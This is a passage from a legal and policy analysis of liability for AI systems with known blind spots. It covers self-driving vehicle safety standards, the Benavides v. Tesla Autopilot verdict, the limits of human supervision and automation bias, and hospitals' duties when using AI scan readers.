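The case for judging AI by its overall record is strongest when the improvement is large. *Automated vehicles* (2026), from Britain's Department for Transport, cites Waymo research covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A separate insurance study covering 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. If results like these hold elsewhere, delaying such cars because of a weakness in fog would leave many more people injured, including pedestrians.

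Supporters of early deployment would accept much smaller safety gains. A RAND report by Kalra and Groves (2017) popularised the idea of allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. The people saved are hard to identify, because nobody knows which crashes were avoided, but their lives count as much as those of people hit in fog.

But making the company pay for the fog crashes would not necessarily prevent those benefits. If each of system B's 24 fog crashes costs $125,000, the total is $3 million, or 3 cents a mile over 100 million miles. That is unlikely to force a good service to shut down. The lives the system saves are therefore a much stronger argument against banning it than against making the company pay compensation.

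The opposing argument is about who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen quote an example from Goodall (2021) in which self-driving cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves a net 900 lives, but pedestrians bear extra risk so that other people can travel more safely. The objection is stronger if the victims are already vulnerable, or if their deaths follow a pattern that an inexpensive repair could prevent. Koopman and Widen list road workers, people with darker skin, and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing among the groups that might suffer in this way.

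They also point out that courts do not normally excuse a particular wrong because of good conduct elsewhere, so someone who saves a thousand lives would still be held responsible for committing a homicide.

A rule against moving any risk would go too far, because almost every safety measure leaves somebody slightly worse off. It also matters whether the same people get both the benefit and the harm. Most pedestrians walk in both fog and clear weather. Suppose a pedestrian's risk varies with the crash rate in the conditions she walks in. If she meets fog as often as the traffic does, system B halves her overall risk. She is worse off only if more than about 35% of her exposure to traffic is in fog, which might be true of someone who works early mornings in a foggy valley.

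The claim that everyone gains on average is more persuasive when a blind spot is tied to an occasional condition, such as fog, than when it is tied to a kind of person. If a van detects wheelchair users poorly in all weather, they have no safer days to offset the risk. Even for fog, the claim does not justify a company omitting a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

Koopman and Widen would require a system to meet several criteria at once:

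- It is at least as safe as human drivers in comparable conditions and vehicles.
- It does not shift risk onto vulnerable groups.
- It almost never drives negligently, and it copes well with other people's mistakes.
- Its developer follows the industry's safety standards.
- None of its particular behaviours creates an unreasonable risk.
- Its developer deals with ethical problems, including secrecy about crashes and the use of human test drivers as scapegoats.

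System B meets the first criterion on average but not in fog. It probably fails the fifth too, unless the company restricts its use. The list is a good guide to what an average leaves out, but it has few numerical thresholds and helps little when criteria conflict. If a system halves deaths among everyone except cyclists, whose risk rises by 1%, the second criterion might keep it off the road. A court has an easier task than a regulator deciding whether to allow the system, because the court can leave the system in use and still make the company pay for a preventable injury.

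### Three sets of official rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and at making the roads safer overall. The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the existing law on careless driving.

The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on three standards: a careful and competent driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The careful and competent standard is higher than the average one, because average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific version of the careful and competent standard, which would compare automated lane-keeping systems with a driver good enough to enter training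 as a driving examiner.

In its draft principles of June 2026, the Department for Transport describes good driving instead of setting a target for crashes. It explains that British trials are too small to produce reliable statistics, and that crash figures would arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle. Under the draft principles, vehicles should adapt to weather and operate only within the limits of their design. Comparisons with people must use similar places and circumstances, and drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. System B's overall average could not show that it meets those principles in fog, although the minister might authorise the system for clear weather only.

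The draft also says that vehicles should avoid any "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group of road users, which allows small increases. A 2020 report for the European Commission was stricter and recommended that no category of road user face a greater risk of harm.

The consultation ran until September 9, 2026. BIBA (2026), the trade body for insurance brokers, reports that the government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027. The full system of regulation is due in late 2027, according to the summary of a parliamentary committee's correspondence in Beyond the Vote (2026). The new standard therefore does not yet govern vehicles on British roads.

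The UN rules use almost the same comparator. A UN forum on vehicle standards approved them on June 24, 2026, and they require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026)). Manufacturers must also have audited safety management systems, monitor their vehicles on the road and record safety data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on such evidence than on tests with a fixed pass mark. Manufacturers therefore have some freedom in how they define the competent driver. In May, Britain proposed guidance that would require them to explain their method, which could be modelling a reference driver or assessing particular behaviours (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)).

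The UN approved two documents because countries belong to different treaties. One is a draft regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including Britain and EU members. The United Nations (2026) notified these countries on July 30, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It was therefore not in force in early December 2026, but could take effect at the end of January 2027. The other document is a technical regulation for a group that includes the United States. Each country in that group has to put it into effect through its own rule-making, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

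American law has a much narrower rule that tests a known blind spot directly. In 2024, NHTSA issued a standard requiring new cars and light vans to brake automatically for pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. In the tests, a vehicle must stop without touching a dummy, at speeds of up to about 40 mph in some scenarios. A vehicle that brakes well by day still fails the standard if it fails at night.

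Under the standard as NHTSA issued it, carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, so no car has to meet it in 2026. Their trade association sued in January 2025 to overturn it. Even if the standard survives unchanged, its precise test would not help much with the delivery company's problem, because the procedure excludes fog and driving toward a low sun.

### What compliance or breach proves

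Breaking an official rule is usually stronger evidence of negligence than obeying it is of care. In most American states, an unexcused breach of a traffic law counts as negligence in itself if the law aims to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of person. The woman was on a crossing, where drivers generally have to give way to pedestrians, so she could rely on that duty without comparing the van's average with anyone's. The company might reply that a computer is not a driver, but some states have dealt with this by statute. Texas, for example, treats the owner of a driving system as its operator under traffic law. The company might also plead that it had tried its best to obey, but that is a weak excuse for an operator that knew its vans could not reliably detect pedestrians at that hour.

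Similarly, if a manufacturer breaks a federal vehicle standard and the breach causes an injury, many courts treat the breach as proof of a defect. But the federal statute expressly provides that meeting a standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law. A jury may still consider compliance, giving it more or less weight depending on how closely the test matches the accident. Passing a night-braking test would be good evidence for the manufacturer if the van had hit someone on a dark road, but almost none if the collision had happened at sunset.

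Federal rules occasionally block a claim. In *Geier v American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because the regulator had deliberately let carmakers choose among several ways of protecting drivers. A carmaker could try the same argument about cameras and radar if NHTSA adopted a rule meant to preserve a choice between them, but rules that simply don't mention radar would not be enough.

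English courts do not treat a breach of traffic rules as automatic proof of negligence. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, either side in a civil case can rely on a failure to follow the Highway Code, but the judge decides how much it matters. Courts will probably treat the new safety principles the same way, since these are mainly meant to guide a minister's decision about a type of vehicle. Authorisation would help the delivery company show that its van could drive safely in the conditions the authorities had considered. It would help much less if the company had later received test results revealing a weakness the authorities did not know about.

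The new EU product liability directive goes further for claims against manufacturers. A court must presume that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this. The directive does not create a presumption that a product is safe because it complies.

The UN rules may help injured people most through the records they require. Someone hit in fog could learn from the vehicle's stored data when it detected her, and from the manufacturer's monitoring reports how often similar vehicles had failed in fog.

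## Warnings, operating limits and human supervision

The delivery company could try to deal with its vans' blind spot by warning people. Painting "This vehicle may not see you in low sun" on every van would cost far less than fitting radar or keeping the vans in the depot.

### Whom a warning can reach

The sign would do almost nothing to protect the woman on the crossing. If she can read it from 30 metres away, she has just over two seconds to read it, believe it and get out of the way of a van travelling at 30 mph. A small child or a blind man could not read it. Relying on the sign also reverses the rules of the road, which require the van to give way to her.

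Under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, a warning protects an occupier of land in England only if it was enough to enable the visitor to be reasonably safe. The Act does not govern vans on a road, but the sign would plainly fail the same test. English statutes also prevent a business from using a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The sign might help the woman's lawyer, since it proves that the company knew of the danger.

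A warning from the maker to the company is far more useful, because the company can change its timetable before anyone gets hurt.

A bystander can sometimes sue a manufacturer for failing to warn somebody else. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) cites *Lopez v. Southern Coatings* (1991), in which a woman sued a paint manufacturer for not warning the painters at her workplace that mixing its paint could affect the breathing of people nearby. But under the rule in *Lopez*, a bystander can lose her claim if the person who should have read the label never did, because an inadequate label can't then have caused the injury.

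### Warning people or changing the design

Suppose the maker could repair the vans' software but sends its customers a warning instead. Under the Restatement (Third) of Products Liability, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. A comment in the older Restatement (Second) let sellers assume that people would read and obey their warnings.

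The Texas Supreme Court preferred the newer approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against doing this and showed a worker flying through the air. The court still upheld his compensation because the manufacturer could have used a safer design for the tyre's inner edge.

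A warning can fail at several points. If 60% of drivers read it, 75% of those remember it months later, and half of those react in time, it works for about 23% of drivers (0.6 × 0.75 × 0.5). A software repair works for everyone who has it installed, whether or not they read the warning.

Sometimes a warning is enough. If a scan reader is unreliable on patients with metal implants and nobody can yet fix it, its developer can tell hospitals to send those scans to a doctor. Hospitals know which patients have implants and can easily follow this instruction. But if the developer's records show that hospitals keep submitting those scans anyway, the developer should probably make the software reject them.

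### A dropped phone on Card Sound Road

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns a manufacturer that told drivers where not to use its system but let them use it there. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. He was using Autopilot, which steered the car and controlled its speed but needed a driver to supervise it. Autopilot's speed was limited to 45 mph on that road, and McGee was pressing the accelerator to go 62 mph.

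In *Benavides*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that the victim in an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash was the driver, who had been drinking. *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party.

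In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times because he was not paying attention. Tesla called these shutdowns strikeouts. Each lasted only for the rest of the drive, so McGee often pulled over, put the car into park and then back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. This took him two and a half minutes on average. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash and was one chime away from another.

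### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with the car

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for strict product liability. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom decided which of their claims and expert opinions could go to a jury.

One theory concerned Autopilot's operating domain, the conditions it was designed to handle. In its manual, Tesla restricted the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, and told drivers not to use it where there might be cyclists or pedestrians. Card Sound Road had cyclists, pedestrians, cross traffic and sharp curves. The car could identify the class of road using its GPS, yet Tesla let drivers turn Autopilot on there.

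Mary Cummings, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, relied on the manual to say that Tesla labelled barriers for the vision system only on or near freeways and highways. Bloom found it reasonable to conclude that letting people use Autopilot where Tesla knew it had not adequately labelled obstacles "effectively renders Autopilot blind". Bloom ruled only that the jury could hear this opinion, not that it was true.

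The opinion also does not match the facts of the crash very well. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alarm. *Benavides* is therefore better evidence about using a system outside its operating domain than about blind spots in the strict sense.

The plaintiffs' second theory was that Tesla monitored drivers badly. Autopilot measured force on the steering wheel, which cannot reveal where a driver is looking. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer, argued that Tesla should have suspended Autopilot for a week after a strikeout. Tesla objected that a longer suspension would have changed the timing of all McGee's later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been off that evening. Bloom called this persuasive but did not require certainty. The plaintiffs have a good reply, which is that the strikeout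 earlier that day would have started a suspension by itself. Tesla later adopted a week-long suspension.

The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have reacted to what it detected. According to Cummings, the car detected the stop sign from 61 metres away, a distance it would cover in 2.2 seconds at 62 mph. If the car had begun braking half a second later, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have stopped about 8 metres past the sign. If it had sounded an alarm and McGee had taken 1.5 seconds to start braking, it would have stopped about 35 metres past the sign. On those figures, automatic braking had a much better chance of preventing the crash than an alarm did.

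Bloom dismissed two of the claims, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She also excluded two of Moore's opinions, that Tesla had trained owners too little and that releasing unfinished "beta" software was dangerous, because he had not explained the basis for either.

### What an adequate warning has to say

The fourth theory was failure to warn. Under Florida law, a warning has to make the possible harm apparent. The car's screen had displayed messages telling McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but they had not mentioned injury or death. Bloom treated those messages as closer to instructions than warnings, so Tesla could not defeat this theory without a trial.

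The manual was much clearer. It warned that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph, and that relying on it could cause serious injury or death. McGee had never read it. That would normally have ended the claim, but the manual was available only electronically, and Cummings testified that it was hard to access. Bloom let the jury decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee's failure to read it.

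Her order reproduces 16 passages from the manual, many of which tell the driver to stay alert at all times. Advice like that is hard to act on because it doesn't identify when the danger is greatest. The maker of the delivery company's vans could write something much more useful:

"When driving toward a sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon, this van fails to detect about 1 pedestrian in 20 and could kill someone. Do not send it out in these conditions without a human driver."

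The company needs this information before it buys the vans, and again whenever an update changes the figure. The people who plan the rounds need it too. A warning during the journey may come too late to help. On Card Sound Road, Autopilot aborted and displayed an alert only 1.65 seconds before the collision.

### Tesla's side of the case

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash because he was pressing the accelerator, and no car would have stopped while its driver was doing that. This is a strong answer to the braking theory. The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot was still steering. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed on while the driver pressed the pedal up to 20% of the way, and that McGee had not pressed it further. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had switched off emergency braking.

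The accelerator matters less to the other design theories. If Autopilot had been unavailable, McGee would have had to steer, which makes it harder to search the floor for a phone. But Moore conceded that McGee could have crashed without Autopilot and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it.

Tesla also argued that the features the plaintiffs wanted were not customary. By its count, more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, but only the Cadillac CT6 confined it to mapped roads, and only four cars used cameras to watch the driver. The plaintiffs' experts pointed to GM and Ford, but Tesla's count seems right for 2019, because Cadillac is a GM brand and Ford did not launch its comparable system until 2021. Tesla added that the Cadillac was a different kind of product, because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel.

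The plaintiffs had better evidence from the National Transportation Safety Board, which had recommended after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash that Tesla and other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have done so in 2019. Bloom held that complying with industry standards is only evidence that a product is not defective, which is consistent with the *T.J. Hooper* rule on custom.

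Tesla's third argument was that more braking can be dangerous. Emergency brakes in 2019 responded to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, and a car that also braked for objects beside the road would sometimes stop unnecessarily. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, adds that the car behind might then hit the stopped car. The plaintiffs answered that Florida law did not require them to propose a better design, only to show that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

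Tesla is generally right about false stops, and it says nobody contradicted its evidence on them at trial. But the car had also detected the end of the drivable road, and slowing down for that is much safer than braking for every parked car. A false chime is also less dangerous than a false stop, although drivers may learn to ignore it.

Finally, Tesla argued that it had no duty to warn of a danger as obvious as speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone. McGee admitted he knew it was his job to watch the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obviously dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and McGee had testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. That is 7%, which would still be 7,000 drivers in a fleet of 100,000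 cars.

That the risk was obvious is a better argument against a driver's claim than against a bystander's. Benavides Leon had not chosen to rely on Autopilot and could do nothing about McGee's inattention.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla liable and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla had reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

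The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says the jury agreed that the car lacked all three design features, but Tesla argued in its motion that nobody can tell which theory the jury accepted. If Tesla is right, nobody can cite the verdict as a finding that Autopilot needed a geofence or that its manual was too hard to find. Those points remain the plaintiffs' arguments, and Tesla's claim that no 2019 car could have prevented the crash also remains an argument.

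In February 2026, Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and business groups filed briefs supporting the company on July 9. No decision had been reported by early December 2026.

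The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of liability. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of recklessness comparable to manslaughter. Tesla relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had followed industry practice and repeatedly warned drivers. Tesla also argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the $200 million to about $128 million. If the cap is instead three times the plaintiffs' whole loss, which was about $129 million before the reduction for McGee's fault, the award is well within it.

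Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This is a weaker argument, because a company can behave recklessly and still bear only a third of the blame for an accident.

Tesla also wants a new trial if the evidence was insufficient for just one of the plaintiffs' theories. The appeals court could therefore set the verdict aside because the evidence didn't support the braking theory, for example, without deciding whether Tesla should have limited where drivers could use Autopilot.

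### How well people supervise machines

Tesla's defence depended on McGee supervising the car, and the delivery company might similarly put a human supervisor in each van at sunset. Experiments suggest this would help, but much less than the company might expect.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had drivers supervise highly reliable automation in cars on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into it while looking straight at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly told some of them about the system's limits. Many seem to have expected the car to deal with the object, which a camera tracking their eyes would not have detected.

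If a supervisor in the delivery company's vans also failed 28% of the time, the vans would still miss 1.4% of pedestrians against a low sun (5% × 28%), or 140 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 in ordinary light. The real rate could be lower, because the van's frequent misses would remind the supervisor not to trust it, or higher, because the same sun dazzles the supervisor.

People also need time to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond, with study averages ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Many of these experiments used simulators, and response time doesn't measure how well people drive after taking over. At 30 mph, a van travels 36 metres in 2.7 seconds and needs another 13 metres to stop. If it can reliably detect pedestrians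 only within 10 metres when facing the sun, an alert on detection would come too late, so the supervisor has to be watching the road already.

Trials on real roads show how difficult it is to keep that up. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot. They triggered 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor. By contrast, the car detected McGee's hands for the last 20 seconds before the crash, while he was looking for his phone.

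Experts who have plenty of time can make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct only 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers chose the errors, so the results don't show how often a real system would mislead radiologists. But a hospital shouldn't assume that doctors who have seen an AI system's mistaken reading of a scan will judge it as accurately as they would have alone.

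A company that relies on human supervisors should therefore measure how often they catch the failures it already knows about. It should also limit how many vans each one watches, give them regular breaks and let them stop a round without asking permission.

### Limits that the machine enforces

The company can reduce its dependence on people by programming the van not to drive in conditions it can't handle. The simplest method is a geofence, which confines a system to mapped areas. It works well for permanent limits, such as a junction where the van misreads the traffic lights, or Card Sound Road, which was outside Autopilot's intended domain at any time of day. It fails if the map is out of date or the satellite signal is wrong, and it can't deal with dangers that come and go, such as a west-facing street that is a problem for the vans only around sunset.

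A better limit for glare would combine the street's direction with the sun's position. At New York's latitude, the sun takes about 53 minutes to sink the last 10 degrees to the horizon around an equinox. The limit could keep the van from entering west-facing streets during that time. But a wet road or a glass building could still reflect the sun into its cameras on another street.

Tesla objected that its system followed lane markings and did not depend on maps, and that a geofence would take a useful safety feature away from attentive drivers. This is a reasonable objection to a crude boundary but a less convincing reason to have no limits, because Tesla already blocked the steering function above 90 mph, with a door open or with the headlights off.

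The van could also monitor its cameras by checking whether they detect lamp posts that its map shows nearby. If they don't, something is probably wrong with the cameras. But a tall lamp post may remain visible when a pedestrian in grey does not, so the van can pass this check while failing to detect the pedestrian. The NHTSA investigation of Tesla concerns a detector that may have had a similar weakness. Making the detector more sensitive causes more false alarms, and the company will be tempted to reduce the sensitivity again.

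A van that detects a problem while driving needs somewhere safe to stop. Stopping in a quiet street is usually harmless, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway can kill someone. Stopping safely also depends on the perception system, which may be what has just failed. In October 2023, another car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision. The robotaxi then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

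Permission to drive can also expire. The company could make each van's permission for low-sun driving lapse after every software update, until the van passes a new test and somebody renews it. If nobody does the test, the van stays in the depot at sunset. Unlike a written policy, this protects against forgetfulness. It fails if people renew permission without thinking, and McGee's two-and-a-half-minute resets show how easily a suspension can become a minor inconvenience. Permission should expire only between journeys, because a van that loses it halfway across a junction creates a new danger.

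Combining several limits helps, but they can fail in the same situation, as a camera and a radar can. For example, an unexpected reflection could make both the timetable and the camera check fail.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act makes several of these precautions legal duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 9, developers must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then use information and training to address the remaining risks.

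Under Article 13, the developer must disclose in clear instructions the system's accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger people. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance on particular groups. A developer that knows its scan reader fails on patients with implants would almost certainly have to tell hospitals.

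Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The mammography experiment suggests that awareness alone won't be enough.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk, they must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which could be useful to someone the system has injured.

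These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into regulated products. Amendments in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

They will not apply directly to the delivery company's vans on either date. The Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, and future rules under those laws will have to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

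The Act also does not give injured people a right to compensation. A national court may treat a breach of Article 26 as evidence of negligence, but a deployer that complies can still be careless. For example, a hospital might train its radiologists well, give them authority to overrule the AI scan reader and keep every log, yet still use the system for the implant scans that the hospital could easily have sent to a doctor.

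## Hospitals, police and shops that use systems built by others

A hospital that uses an AI scan reader probably did not build it and can't inspect how it works. Most police forces and shops that use face recognition are in the same position.

### Selbst's argument about foreseeability

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that negligence law may fail the victims of decisions that people make with AI's help. A person is negligent only if more care would have prevented the harm. When a system flags a rare disease that a doctor had not considered, she may have no sound basis for accepting or rejecting the suggestion, because such systems are meant to find patterns that doctors can't. If she can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, taking more care won't prevent the harm.

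Selbst accepts that the harm is foreseeable in the usual legal sense, since anyone can predict that a diagnostic system will sometimes be wrong and harm patients. But the doctor can't predict which answers are wrong, so a court would have to hold her liable for every error or for none. Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to choose strict liability. So even if AI reduces the number of injuries, many of the people still injured could go without compensation.

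Selbst treats perception as an exception, because a person can usually see when a machine has mistaken a bus for a dog. Similarly, a radiologist can look at a scan again, and a shop assistant can compare a customer with the photograph that triggered an alert, although people often misjudge strangers' faces. But a nurse can't see how much oxygen is in a patient's blood, so she can't check a sensor this way.

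Much of Selbst's argument does not hold when a blind spot is documented. For example, a doctor may know that the scan reader misses disease in 4% of ordinary cases and 30% of cases with metal implants. She still can't tell which implant results are wrong, but she doesn't need to, because she can read all the implant scans herself.

Selbst allows that if people catalogue a system's errors, mysterious failures may turn out to follow patterns, and courts can expect users to respond to them. One model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk, probably because such patients had received treatment sooner. Its designers found the pattern because they had made the model easy to interpret. In Selbst's view, a doctor who knew of the pattern and failed to overrule the model could be liable for malpractice.

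Documenting a blind spot helps less if the user can't recognise the dangerous cases in advance. Suppose the developer reports that its AI scan reader misses tumours with faint edges. A doctor would have to find those tumours first to know which scans to set aside. The hospital would therefore have to decide whether to use the reader at all, or only as a second opinion.

Selbst assumes that somebody has already made that decision by the time a doctor uses the system. This is fair to the doctor, but the hospital can reconsider its choice whenever new test results arrive. American hospitals can be directly liable for choosing incompetent doctors, and a patient could argue that the same duty covers AI. Courts have not settled this. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a case about jaw implants, the New Mexico Court of Appeals left open whether a hospital must investigate devices that its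 doctors select. The court worried that hospitals would repeat the regulator's work with much less data. For that reason, the law should not demand original research from every hospital, but it should still expect hospitals to heed a warning in the developer's instructions.

### What a careful buyer does

Reading the developer's stated limits takes very little effort, so even a village clinic should do it and tell the staff who use the system what those limits are. If the developer gives only average results, the buyer should ask for results by condition and group. A large hospital network can require this in the contract, but the clinic may get no answer.

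A supplier's secrecy does not always excuse the organisation that uses its system. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that a police force had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether its face-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The court thought this understandable but held that the force still had to meet its own duty under equality law. A hospital sued in negligence could expect a court to reject the same excuse, because the hospital could have tested the AI reader, restricted its use or bought another.

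A hospital can test a reader on old scans whose diagnoses doctors have since confirmed. Out of 20 confirmed cases of disease in patients with implants, a reader with the 30% blind spot would miss about six on average, while one with a 4% miss rate would miss fewer than one. If 1 implant scan in 100 shows the disease, finding 20 cases takes about 2,000 scans. Detecting a smaller problem, such as a rise in the miss rate from 4% to 8%, takes roughly 200 confirmed cases. A hospital network might have that many, but a clinic might not see them in decades.

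Reasonable care should therefore require the network to do more testing than the clinic, which could rely on pooled results from similar hospitals. The clinic's patients are equally entitled to safety, so if nobody has tested the reader on people like them, the clinic has a stronger reason to restrict its use.

Excluding the cases that a system handles badly works only if somebody else can handle them. A clinic without a radiologist can send an implant scan elsewhere, but a two-day wait for the result may be harmless for a slow-growing tumour and disastrous for a bleed in the brain. In an emergency the clinic might reasonably use the system anyway, provided that its doctors don't treat a "no bleed" result as proof.

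The buyer also has to monitor results by group after it starts using the system. If doctors review only the scans the reader flags, they will find its false alarms but none of its misses. They also need to reread some of the scans it clears, but that can be slow. Suppose the reader clears about 2,000 implant scans, six of them wrongly. Rereading a random 500 would find only one or two of the six. Later diagnoses can reveal more, if the hospital links them to the original scans.

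It is sensible for the hospital to decide in advance what result would make it stop using the AI reader. Otherwise, staff who depend on the reader may explain away each new miss. An American or English court could expect these precautions even without a statute like the EU AI Act.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

A doctor's liability depends on more than whether the AI was right. Suppose a patient could take either the standard drug or a newer one that doctors rarely use for the condition. The AI recommends one, and the doctor either follows the advice or prescribes the other.

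| AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard drug, correctly | No injury | Injury, probably liable |
| Standard drug, wrongly | Injury, probably not liable | No injury |
| Newer drug, correctly | No injury | Injury, probably not liable |
| Newer drug, wrongly | Injury, probably liable | No injury |

A doctor who prescribes the standard drug is usually safe from liability because most American states judge doctors by professional custom. This gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, and to ignore its advice to do something unusual even when that advice is good. Their legal position could change as more doctors use AI. Following its advice may become one accepted practice, and much later, rejecting it might be considered careless.

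Ordinary people may be more lenient toward doctors who follow AI than the grid suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a doctor's decision harmed a patient. Participants generally found it fairly reasonable to follow the AI's advice, even when it recommended non-standard care. They judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting the AI's advice when it recommended standard care.

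A known blind spot changes what counts as standard practice for doctors who read scans. If the AI's instructions tell doctors to read implant scans themselves, a doctor who accepts its "no disease" result on one has not followed standard practice, even if colleagues accept such results on other scans. A doctor who rejects the AI's advice on an implant scan has a much better defence than one who simply distrusts computers.

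### How mock jurors judge radiologists

An experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025 tested how potential jurors judge a radiologist who misses an abnormality. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants read about either a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer, with 652 in one group and 682 in the other. Each participant read one of five accounts of what the AI had done, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

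| What participants learned | Sided with patient: brain bleed | Sided with patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

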